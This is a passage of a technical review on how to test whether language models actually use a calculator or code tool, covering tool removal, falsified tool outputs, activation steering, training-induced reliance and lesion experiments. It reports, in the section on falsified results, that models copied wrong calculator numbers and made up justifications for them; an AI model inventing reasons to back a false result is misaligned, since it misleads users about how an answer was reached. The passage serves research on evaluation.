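The differences between successive conditions add up to the calculator gain:

$$\text{calculator gain} = \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{protocol}} + \Delta_{\text{execution}}$$

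For Qwen3-32B, the format cost 12.8 points, the calling protocol cost 27.6, and the calculator's results restored 24.8, for a net loss of 15.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the protocol causes most of the drop in score on these problems. However, their measure of the protocol's effect combines two effects. Making calls may disrupt the model's reasoning, but a model that sends a sum to an empty calculator also gets no result back. A model that relied completely on the calculator would score close to zero in this condition, even if making calls did not disrupt its reasoning.

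Comparing the calling format alone with the working calculator avoids this problem, because a model that calls the working calculator receives the results. Calling it lowered scores by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini, but by only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. The prompt format accounts for most of Qwen3-32B's net loss.

These losses fell mainly on problems that the models could solve without a calculator. Qwen3-4B got 1,198 problems wrong with the working calculator but had failed only about a fifth of them without one. This was partly because it stopped too early. When the researchers added a small classifier that could make the model take another step before answering, its score on a separate set of problems rose from 50.6% to 69.1%.

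The calculator in the last row of the table returned the right answer to the whole problem, whatever expression the model sent. GPT-4.1-mini still got nearly 18% of the problems wrong. In most of the remaining failures of the two Qwen models, the calculator's last output was correct but the model gave a different answer. The models could have ignored the calculator, or they may have treated the final answer as an intermediate result. In the problem about Gary's chickens, a model that sends 4 × 8 as its first step would get back 1344, the number of eggs in a week, and might continue multiplying.

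### Switching off execution partway through a task

Removing the tool also removes the program the model would have written and the output it would have seen. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* switched off code execution after a successful step but left that step's program and output visible to the models, which still did no better than chance on the next step.

The task is to reconstruct a hidden logical rule one term at a time. Each new term involves three of 12 inputs, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 (0.45%) chance of being right. To isolate the next term, the model has to calculate the effect of every term already found, so the work grows at each step.

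The result is clear because the models already had 32 terms when they lost the ability to run code, far more than they could handle alone. Even Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, found none of 100 terms without code when it already had 255, but 49 of 50 with code. By contrast, if a calculator stopped working after returning 32 for 4 × 8, many models would work out 32 × 6 themselves, and their success would not show whether they had used the calculator's answer.

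### Giving the model a false result

Suppose the calculator wrongly returns 137 for 120 + 16, and the model answers 137. If the model normally gets this sum right, it has almost certainly used the calculator's result. Unlike removing the calculator, this test works on sums the model can do by itself.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that falsified the calculator's output. The researchers generated 300 expressions with three numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and put an incorrect calculator output in the prompt. They made the output wrong by replacing a digit, changing the magnitude or reversing the sign, so a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25.

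The five models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, often copied the calculator's wrong number and made up a justification for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 47% below the best result without a calculator. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 handled a reversed sign much better than the other errors. A warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it wrote out its reasoning, but raised GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

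Newer models can behave in much the same way. *MemToC* (2026) checks whether the model's own answer and the tool's answer are correct, then observes which one the model gives. Whether the tool was right seems to have made little difference to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They followed a correct tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases and kept a correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5–17.1%. When both answers were wrong, they still repeated the tool's in 78.4–86.0% of cases.

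Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. In 40–60% of wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model kept its own result. Counting only wrong answers exaggerates this tendency, because it excludes conflicts that the model resolved correctly by accepting the output. The models also wrote the code themselves, so a surprising output could have come from a mistake in the program, which is less of a concern with a calculator's result for 120 + 16.

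Such conflicts are common even when nobody falsifies the tool's result. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), the model's own answer differed from the tool's on an average of 49.8% of test questions from GSM8K and four other benchmarks. An experimenter could use these cases to learn which source the model follows. But if the tool is right, they include only problems that the model gets wrong by itself, so the experimenter needs a false result to create a conflict on problems the model gets right.

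Experimenters should count how often the final answer follows from the false number, because a wrong answer can have other causes. They should also insert the false number while the model is working. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), an audit of models that use tools to examine images, replaces every tool result during the run. Editing a finished transcript would be less reliable because the model's later reasoning depends on the original results. If a transcript says "so the total is 136" two lines after the calculator's output, changing that output to 137 leaves the correct total in the transcript.

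A model may also report a problem when no fault was planted. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in tools for tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and ran six models 1,920 times. The models treated explicit error messages as a problem in 91.3% of cases and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without a planted fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced real errors. The 58.8% figure therefore greatly overstates how well the models detect wrong values.

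Kraishan also found that a prompt asking the model to check each result did not improve detection, unlike the warning in *Tools Fail*, possibly because a model can redo a sum but often cannot independently check a price or an account balance. Models built to reason at length had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary versions from the same families.

Falsifying the calculator's result can make a model seem to rely on its own arithmetic when it normally copies the calculator. For example, a model might copy any result that looks reasonable but reject −25 as the answer to (2 + 3) × 5. Small errors reduce this risk, but a model that redoes every calculation can reject even a small error.

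### Stopping the model from calling

Experimenters can also leave the calculator in place and suppress the model's decision to call it. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model didn't need the calls.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, did this with a tool for running code. Their prompts required every step to begin with a heading, such as Reasoning or Code. They recorded the activations at these headings in $N$ sample solutions and calculated

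$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_{\text{reasoning},i} - \bar h_{\text{code},i}\right)$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation at that kind of heading in solution $i$. Adding $v$ as the model was about to write a heading steered it away from code and towards reasoning in words. Removing the part of the activations that lay along $v$ had the opposite effect and increased the number of calls. The table shows average calls per mathematics problem and accuracy in percent.

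| Model | Calls, normal | Calls, suppressed | Calls, increased | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, suppressed | Accuracy, increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 | 0.56 | 4.82 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 2.35 | 0.52 | 2.66 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1.55 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
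| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 | 0.82 | 4.31 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 60.5 |

Most of the models lost little accuracy when they stopped calling the calculator, and Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the calls were redundant. Mistral-7B is weak evidence for this because it solved so few problems that it had little accuracy to lose. Mistral-Small, the most accurate of the five, lost 10.6 points.

Accuracy also fell in every model when the researchers increased the number of calls. Mistral-7B scored 11.8% whether they increased or reduced the calls. Some of the loss may therefore come from disturbing the activations rather than from the missing calls. If so, the calls mattered even less than the table suggests.

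A random vector of the same length would help measure that disturbance. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this control in a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B. Subtracting their vector stopped every call in tests with web search, database and email tools, while subtracting a random vector changed no decisions. In long conversations with many tools, their vector stopped 36.7% of calls and the random one 1.5%. They measured only whether the model called a tool, so their results don't show whether the calls mattered.

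Gong and colleagues also found a simpler way to suppress calls, which is to delete the part of the prompt that sets out the format of a call. That part alone made the model call on nearly every coding request, and deleting it almost eliminated calls. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that the prompt format can itself change accuracy. Steering avoids this problem because it keeps the prompt the same in both conditions.

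If accuracy remains stable when an experimenter suppresses the calculator calls, by any method, this shows only that the model could manage without them. The model may still have copied every result when it did call the calculator.

### Reliance acquired in training

Training can also make a model more reliant on a tool. Zeng and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with code. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, and they rewarded only correct final answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average number of tool calls on a set of competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training.

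This is what such a reward encourages. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and let $p_0$ be the chance of a right answer without a call and $p_1$ the chance with one. If calls are free, making one pays whenever $p_1 > p_0$, however small the difference. Zeng and colleagues then deducted 0.05 from the reward for a right answer for each call. A single call now pays only if

$$0.95\,p_1 - (1 - p_1) > p_0 - (1 - p_0)$$

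which simplifies to $p_1 > 1.026\,p_0$. A model that is right 95% of the time by itself would have to be right more than 97.4% of the time with a call. After training with this penalty, Qwen2.5-7B made 0.3 calls per GSM8K problem instead of 2.2, and its accuracy was unchanged at about 92%.

A model that always has a calculator during training might also lose the ability to work without one. A student project tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the Countdown number puzzle. The students first used solutions from a larger model to teach it to call a calculator often, then trained it further with reinforcement learning under three conditions. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

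| Calculator during reinforcement learning | Tested without calculator | Tested with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Never available | 0.368 | 0.484 |
| Always available | 0.036 | 0.543 |
| Gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.488 |

The model that always had the calculator almost never succeeded without it, but this doesn't show that it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. In about two thirds of its attempts without the calculator, it kept writing calls that got no answer. In one attempt, it had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It sent 73 − 49 − 41, which equals −17, and then wrote call after call until it ran out of space, 135 in all. The model may have been able to add and subtract as well as before but unable to stop calling the calculator. Giving it plain sums while blocking the calls would help to distinguish between these explanations.

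The evidence is also thin, because the students trained each version once and tested it on 50 puzzles. When they started from a model with only a weak habit of calling the calculator, constant access to it did no harm. That model scored 0.579 without the calculator, compared with 0.551 for the version that never had one. The collapse may therefore require a strong calling habit before reinforcement learning begins.

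The students cite Zeng and colleagues for the idea that an ability collapses when the tool is removed, but that paper is mainly about unnecessary calls, and one of its results is evidence against the idea. ReTool-32B had learned to use code through reinforcement learning, yet on more than half of a mixed set of school and competition problems, it still succeeded in over 90% of its attempts without a tool. A much larger model may be less vulnerable to losing its tool.

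### When impairment adds something

If a model is already good at arithmetic, removing the calculator or suppressing calls mostly shows that the model can solve the problems without it. Only falsifying the calculator's result directly tests whether the model uses the calculator on those problems. This also requires no access to the model's weights, so it is the better first experiment for many purposes.

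Impairing the model's arithmetic leaves the calculator correct, so a model that rejects suspicious numbers is less likely to reject the calculator's results. The experimenter can then see whether those results are enough for a correct answer when the model can't do the sums itself. A false result can't show that, because using it makes the answer wrong. If a model copies false results and also recovers after an impairment by using the calculator, the two tests support each other. If it rejects false results but still recovers, it may ordinarily check the calculator against its own arithmetic.

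| Intervention | Question it answers | What it misses | When impairment adds something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the calculator | Does having it raise accuracy? | Use of results on problems the model can solve alone | The model already does most of the sums correctly |
| Return an empty result | Can the model recover when a call gives it nothing? | Whether a low score comes from disruption or from the missing result | The model does the sum itself after an empty result |
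| Disable execution partway | Does the model need to keep running the tool? | Reliance on easy steps that the model can take over | The remaining steps are within the model's ability |
| Falsify the result | Does the returned number change the answer? | Ordinary use by a model that rejects suspicious results | The model rejects false results, or the question is whether correct ones are enough |
| Suppress calls | Could the model have managed without calling? | Whether it used the results when it did call | Accuracy holds up without the calls |
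| Train with a permanent calculator, then remove it | Does constant access make the model worse without it? | Whether the model lost its arithmetic or can't stop calling | The model still does plain sums well when it can't call |

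## When does the test give the wrong answer?

The test can lead an experimenter to conclude that the calculator produced answers the model worked out itself, or that a model does not use the calculator when it normally does. Both mistakes usually happen because the impairment did something other than what the experimenter intended.

### Other parts of the model can take over

Switching off part of a language model often does less harm than expected because later layers partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt. A later attention layer then sometimes contributed more to the model's original answer, and late MLP layers,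 which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect, $DE$, is the amount that the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. When they ablated the head, they calculated

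$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but the amount was erratic. For the same head, later layers restored almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

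Part of this is a side effect of how models scale their activations. Before calculating the logits, the model divides its final activations by a number $S$ that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains is scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

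With a logit of 20 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, rescaling adds 0.40 to the logit and turns a direct loss of 0.5 into 0.51, so the net loss is only 0.11. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair. At least in models like Llama, rescaling doesn't undermine the calculator test, because it multiplies every logit by the same factor and so can't change which answer ranks first.

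Neither study looked at arithmetic, but self-repair could still interfere with an impairment. Switching off components one at a time can miss important ones because others compensate, which might be why Yu and Ananiadou found no single head that mattered much for multiplication. Switching off sets of components together, as Naganna and colleagues did with neurons, reduces this risk.

Self-repair can also restore most of the arithmetic on some prompts but leave it missing on others. If an experimenter confirms the damage on bare sums but the model recovers on word problems, the experimenter will credit the calculator with answers that the model computed itself. The experimenter should therefore measure accuracy with and without the calculator on the same problems, so that the score without it includes any self-repair. Because the calculator instructions change the prompt, it also helps to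 test the impaired model with those instructions in place and the calls blocked.

A damaged model can recover much more with training. In one informal experiment, a researcher set a single weight in the open model OLMo-1B to zero, which raised its perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and trained only a list of numbers to add to the row of weights that had contained the deleted one. After 400 steps of training to match the original model's outputs, perplexity fell to 25.2, a recovery of about 93% of the lost performance on a logarithmic scale.

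The patch pointed in a very different direction from the original row, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13, so it did not simply restore the old weight. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse, so the new route seems to use many connections. This experiment measured general text prediction, and the repair needed deliberate training, so it doesn't show that a model would regain arithmetic by itself. But if fine-tuning does restore arithmetic, it could do so through weights that the impairment never changed, and checking that the deleted weights are still zero would not detect this.

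### Writing the sum out

A model that can no longer add 347 and 485 in one step may still manage 7 + 5, and adding in columns requires little more than that. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to process an image of one column at a time, while ordinary software moved it from column to column and wrote down its outputs. Only 242 different columns are possible, even allowing for blanks and carries, and Mohsenvand proved that a model that gets all of them right in this arrangement will add numbers of any length correctly. A model that writes freely has to keep track of the columns itself and may lose its place. Even so, an impairment that spares one-digit sums leaves the model a way to do much larger ones.

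Damaging the written steps is difficult too, because they repeat information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that added numbers in writing. Dalton stopped the model from attending to the passage that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)". In the finished version, this disrupted the relevant digit hardly more often than hiding a random passage did. Hiding the previous passage as well, where the model had usually just worked out the carry, was clearly more disruptive than hiding a random pair of passages. The model could probably recover the carry from nearby text when only one mention was hidden.

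Written workarounds mislead most when the model can write more in one condition than in the other. Suppose an experimenter demands immediate answers without the calculator, and the impaired model gets none right. With the calculator available, the model can write at any length, and it adds in columns instead of using the tool. Its score recovers, so it appears to rely on the calculator. The one-token sums that Shrestha and colleagues used can show that the impairment has damaged calculation itself, but they can't rule out this kind of recovery because they leave no room for written steps.

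The test can also make the opposite error and underestimate how much the model uses the calculator. In the earlier worked example, the model sends 70% of its calculations to the calculator, and the impairment lowers its own arithmetic from 0.95 to 0.10. Suppose the model writes sums out only when it has no calculator, and gets 60% of them right that way despite the impairment. The drop without the calculator is then 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.315, while the drop with the calculator is still 0.230. The estimated share of calculations sent to the calculator becomes 1 − 0.230/0.315, or 0.27 instead of 0.70.

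Experimenters can avoid much of this by allowing the same amount of writing in every condition and including one-digit sums, with and without a carry, among the checks. A workaround, unlike self-repair, is also visible in the transcript. If the transcript contains a column of digits and no calculator call, the model did the arithmetic itself.

### Failures that have little to do with arithmetic

An ablated model may also fail simply because its activations are abnormal. Rushing and Nanda found that setting outputs to zero changes the overall size of the activations the most. For one head in a small model, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the divisor $S$ at its original value. Another option is path patching, which changes a component's influence only along chosen routes through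 the model. Zeros are not always a problem, since Roll and colleagues got broadly similar symptoms when they replaced weights with their averages instead.

Impairing a model's arithmetic can cause other failures that are easy to mistake for bad arithmetic. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) gives examples from word problems in which zeroing selected attention heads made the model fail to state its final answer, or mix the worked example from the prompt into the new problem. A program that extracts the last number would mark both as arithmetic errors.

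Switching off the same number of random neurons is a helpful control, but it may not be a fair comparison. Neurons that matter for arithmetic may be more active during sums than random ones, so setting them to zero would disturb the activations more. A stricter control would switch off other neurons whose removal changes the activations by about the same amount.

The kind of mistake is another clue. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that, in long additions, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from either shifting one number sideways before adding or carrying wrongly in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10. If a mildly impaired model makes more mistakes like these, its arithmetic has probably got worse. If it writes fragments or repeats the question, general disruption is more likely. This clue is less useful when the impairment is strong,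 because we wouldn't expect near misses from a model with no arithmetic left.

General measures of text quality can miss serious damage. When Mohsenvand taught a model arithmetic, an early version of the training changed perplexity by only 0.65% but lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions by 16.4 points. A later version lowered the model's score by only 1.6 points on 250 GSM8K problems, but those problems had already been used to compare several candidates. On 1,069 fresh problems, the loss was 5.8 points. Impairing a model's arithmetic could also leave it able to predict text as well as before but much worse at following the instructions for a tool call.

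Experimenters should also run the checks on the exact version of the model that they will test with the calculator. Compressing one of Mohsenvand's early models to 4 bits moved the correct output on some steps from 9.4 logits above the highest-scoring wrong output to 8.9 below it.

### When the intervention misses

Researchers can locate information about a calculation inside a model and still fail to control the calculation. Dalton tried to make Olmo-3-7B-Instruct add as though a carry had appeared or disappeared. For example, a false carry into the tens in 324 + 452 should change the answer from 776 to 786.

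Probes could read the carries from the model's activations, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not control the carries. Dalton then used a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems. It gave the predicted answer for one of 64 test pairs (1.6%) in an early version of the model and eight of 64 (12.5%) in the finished one. Replacing whole activations just before the model calculated the relevant column failed on all of another 64 pairs. A method with a true success rate of 4.6% would fail on all 64 about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't prove that the method never works, but it is clearly unreliable.

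Dalton suggests that the model may spread the carry over many components or represent it in a form that these methods can't capture. The interventions may also have been in the wrong place. In Mohsenvand's experiments, when the model with 0.8 billion weights processed a single column, shifting its activations after layer 20 produced the chosen result in 79 of 80 additions, but the same shift at layer 15 or earlier never did. That model does each step in one pass and was specially trained to do so, however, so its arithmetic is probably much easier to control than that of a model writing a long solution.

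Dalton's interventions had to set a carry to a chosen value, but an impairment only has to break carrying, which is easier. If the impairment misses the arithmetic completely, the model will still pass the check on plain sums, so the experimenter will know that the impairment failed. The test can mislead when the impairment breaks only part of the arithmetic. For example, a model that can no longer carry can still answer 324 + 452, which needs no carrying. An experimenter who checks the damage on sums with many carries, then tests the model on word problems that need none, will mistake the surviving arithmetic for use of the calculator.

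### What a selective deficit proves

Lesions can appear selective on the material researchers used to find them but have much broader effects elsewhere. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model sound like a person with a particular type of aphasia when it tells the story of Cinderella or explains how to make a sandwich. People with Broca's aphasia speak in broken fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts scored each attempt. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Switching off 101 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat changed its fluent story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

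When the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions answered other prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions had impaired the models more broadly. A typical lesioned model got 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition right, compared with 8.5 when intact. On knowledge questions, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89, which reduces its probability to about 41% of the original value. The lesions for the two types also typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and overall they shared about three times as many heads as expected by chance.

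If researchers choose neurons because removing them makes the model get a particular list of sums wrong, removing them could also damage the model broadly. Checks on the impairment therefore need to cover problems, formats and abilities that were not used to choose the neurons.

The same study shows that a lesion's effect can disappear without the lost ability returning. Removing the direction associated with a lesion from the activations made the aphasia-like answer disappear in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51. Most of the resulting answers were garbled. Likewise, a changed answer from an impaired model with a calculator counts as a recovery only if it is correct.

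Even if an impairment destroys arithmetic, leaves formulation intact and passes all these checks, the two abilities might still draw on the same resources, with arithmetic needing more of them. For example, if arithmetic needs 90% of some shared capacity and formulation needs 50%, damage that reduces the capacity to 70% will destroy only arithmetic.

Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, a pair of cases with opposite deficits. Nieder's two patients come close, since one had trouble with simple sums and the other with the principles behind them. For a language model, researchers would also need an impairment that destroys formulation but spares arithmetic. Reducing a single shared capacity can't produce both results, because the ability that needs more of it would always fail first.

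A double dissociation still doesn't prove that the model has separate parts for the two abilities. Roll and colleagues cite work from 1993 by Plaut and Shallice, who damaged small neural networks by varying amounts and produced opposite deficits even though the networks had no separate modules.

The calculator test needs only one damaged model that can formulate problems but can't calculate, and experimenters can measure both abilities directly. Whether the intact model handles these abilities in separate modules matters only if experimenters want to describe how that model is organised.

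### Right answers from weaker reasoning

A high score with the calculator shows that the final answers are right, but the reasoning behind them may still be wrong. *From Proof to Program* compares how seven models do on 1,000 competition problems with and without a tool for running Python code. Code helps with these problems but isn't enough to solve them. The table shows averages in percent. One language model judged the pairwise comparison, and another scored the individual steps.

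| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Solution preferred in pairwise comparison | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Score for the soundness of the steps | 76.7 | 71.1 |

The largest gain in accuracy was o4-mini's, from 45.1% to 64.4%. But its solutions left out slightly more of the reference steps, and its soundness score fell from 73.6 to 67.9. With the tool, the models' mistakes shifted from arithmetic towards faulty logic and unjustified assumptions.

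The decline in quality was modest and did not affect every model on every measure. The judge slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with code to its solutions without, and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code. The researchers assessed reasoning only on problems with correct final answers. Models solved more problems with code, so if the extra problems were harder, some of the apparent decline could be due to the problems rather than the tool.

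An impaired model could also recover its score by a method that avoids the reasoning under study. Suppose a problem asks for the width of a rectangle that has an area of 84 and is 5 longer than it is wide. A model can send 6 × 11 to the calculator, get 66, then send 7 × 12 and get 84, without ever writing an equation. A code tool makes such searches easier because one short program can try every whole number, so a calculator that accepts one expression at a time is better for this test. Experimenters should also read the expressions and count the calls as well as scoring the answers. Several wrong guesses before the right one suggest a search, even if the final expression is correct.

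### Do the results carry over to leading models?

Most of the evidence on impairing arithmetic comes from open models with no more than 8 billion weights, and larger models may be harder to impair. Roll and colleagues found many symptoms after damaging single components in models with about 1 billion weights. At 7 billion, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so they had to damage several layers at once. Instruction-tuned models also showed 81% fewer symptoms than base models, so an experiment on a base model may overstate how much the same damage would harm a chat model. Precise control also seems harder in larger models, since Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps worked about half as often in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B version.

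Small models can also be poor subjects because their arithmetic is already weak. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three digits by four, and required an immediate answer. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Yet Qwen3.5-2B's answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size. A calculator test should therefore avoid multiple-choice problems, where a rough estimate may be enough to pick the right option.

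Leading models are much better at arithmetic. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems (sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits) and let them write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Correct answers out of 220 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without a chain of thought | 23 |

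The top three models got every product right and made all their mistakes on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The five open-weight models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on long problems.

An earlier generation of models did worse when Bie and colleagues asked them to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give "just the answer". GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most of the models they tested already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The two tests allowed different amounts of working, so the gap between their results doesn't reflect progress alone.

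Bie and colleagues also found that carrying errors appear to be largely independent of one another. If a model makes a mistake in each borderline column with probability $p$, it will get all $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 2%, that probability is 98% for a sum with one such column and 67% for a sum with 20. A model can therefore fail often on very long sums and hardly ever on the short ones in school problems.

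The calculator gain reveals little about a model that rarely gets a school-sized sum wrong, so impairment is most useful for such models. How these models use the tool still matters. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. But these models are also the hardest to impair, because if a model is closed, only its developers and people they give access to could do it.

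For everyone else, the best available subjects are the strongest open-weight models. They do enough arithmetic that losing the ability would be noticeable. But they can write out long calculations, so an impairment would have to last through thousands of tokens of working, not just affect the answer after a single equals sign.
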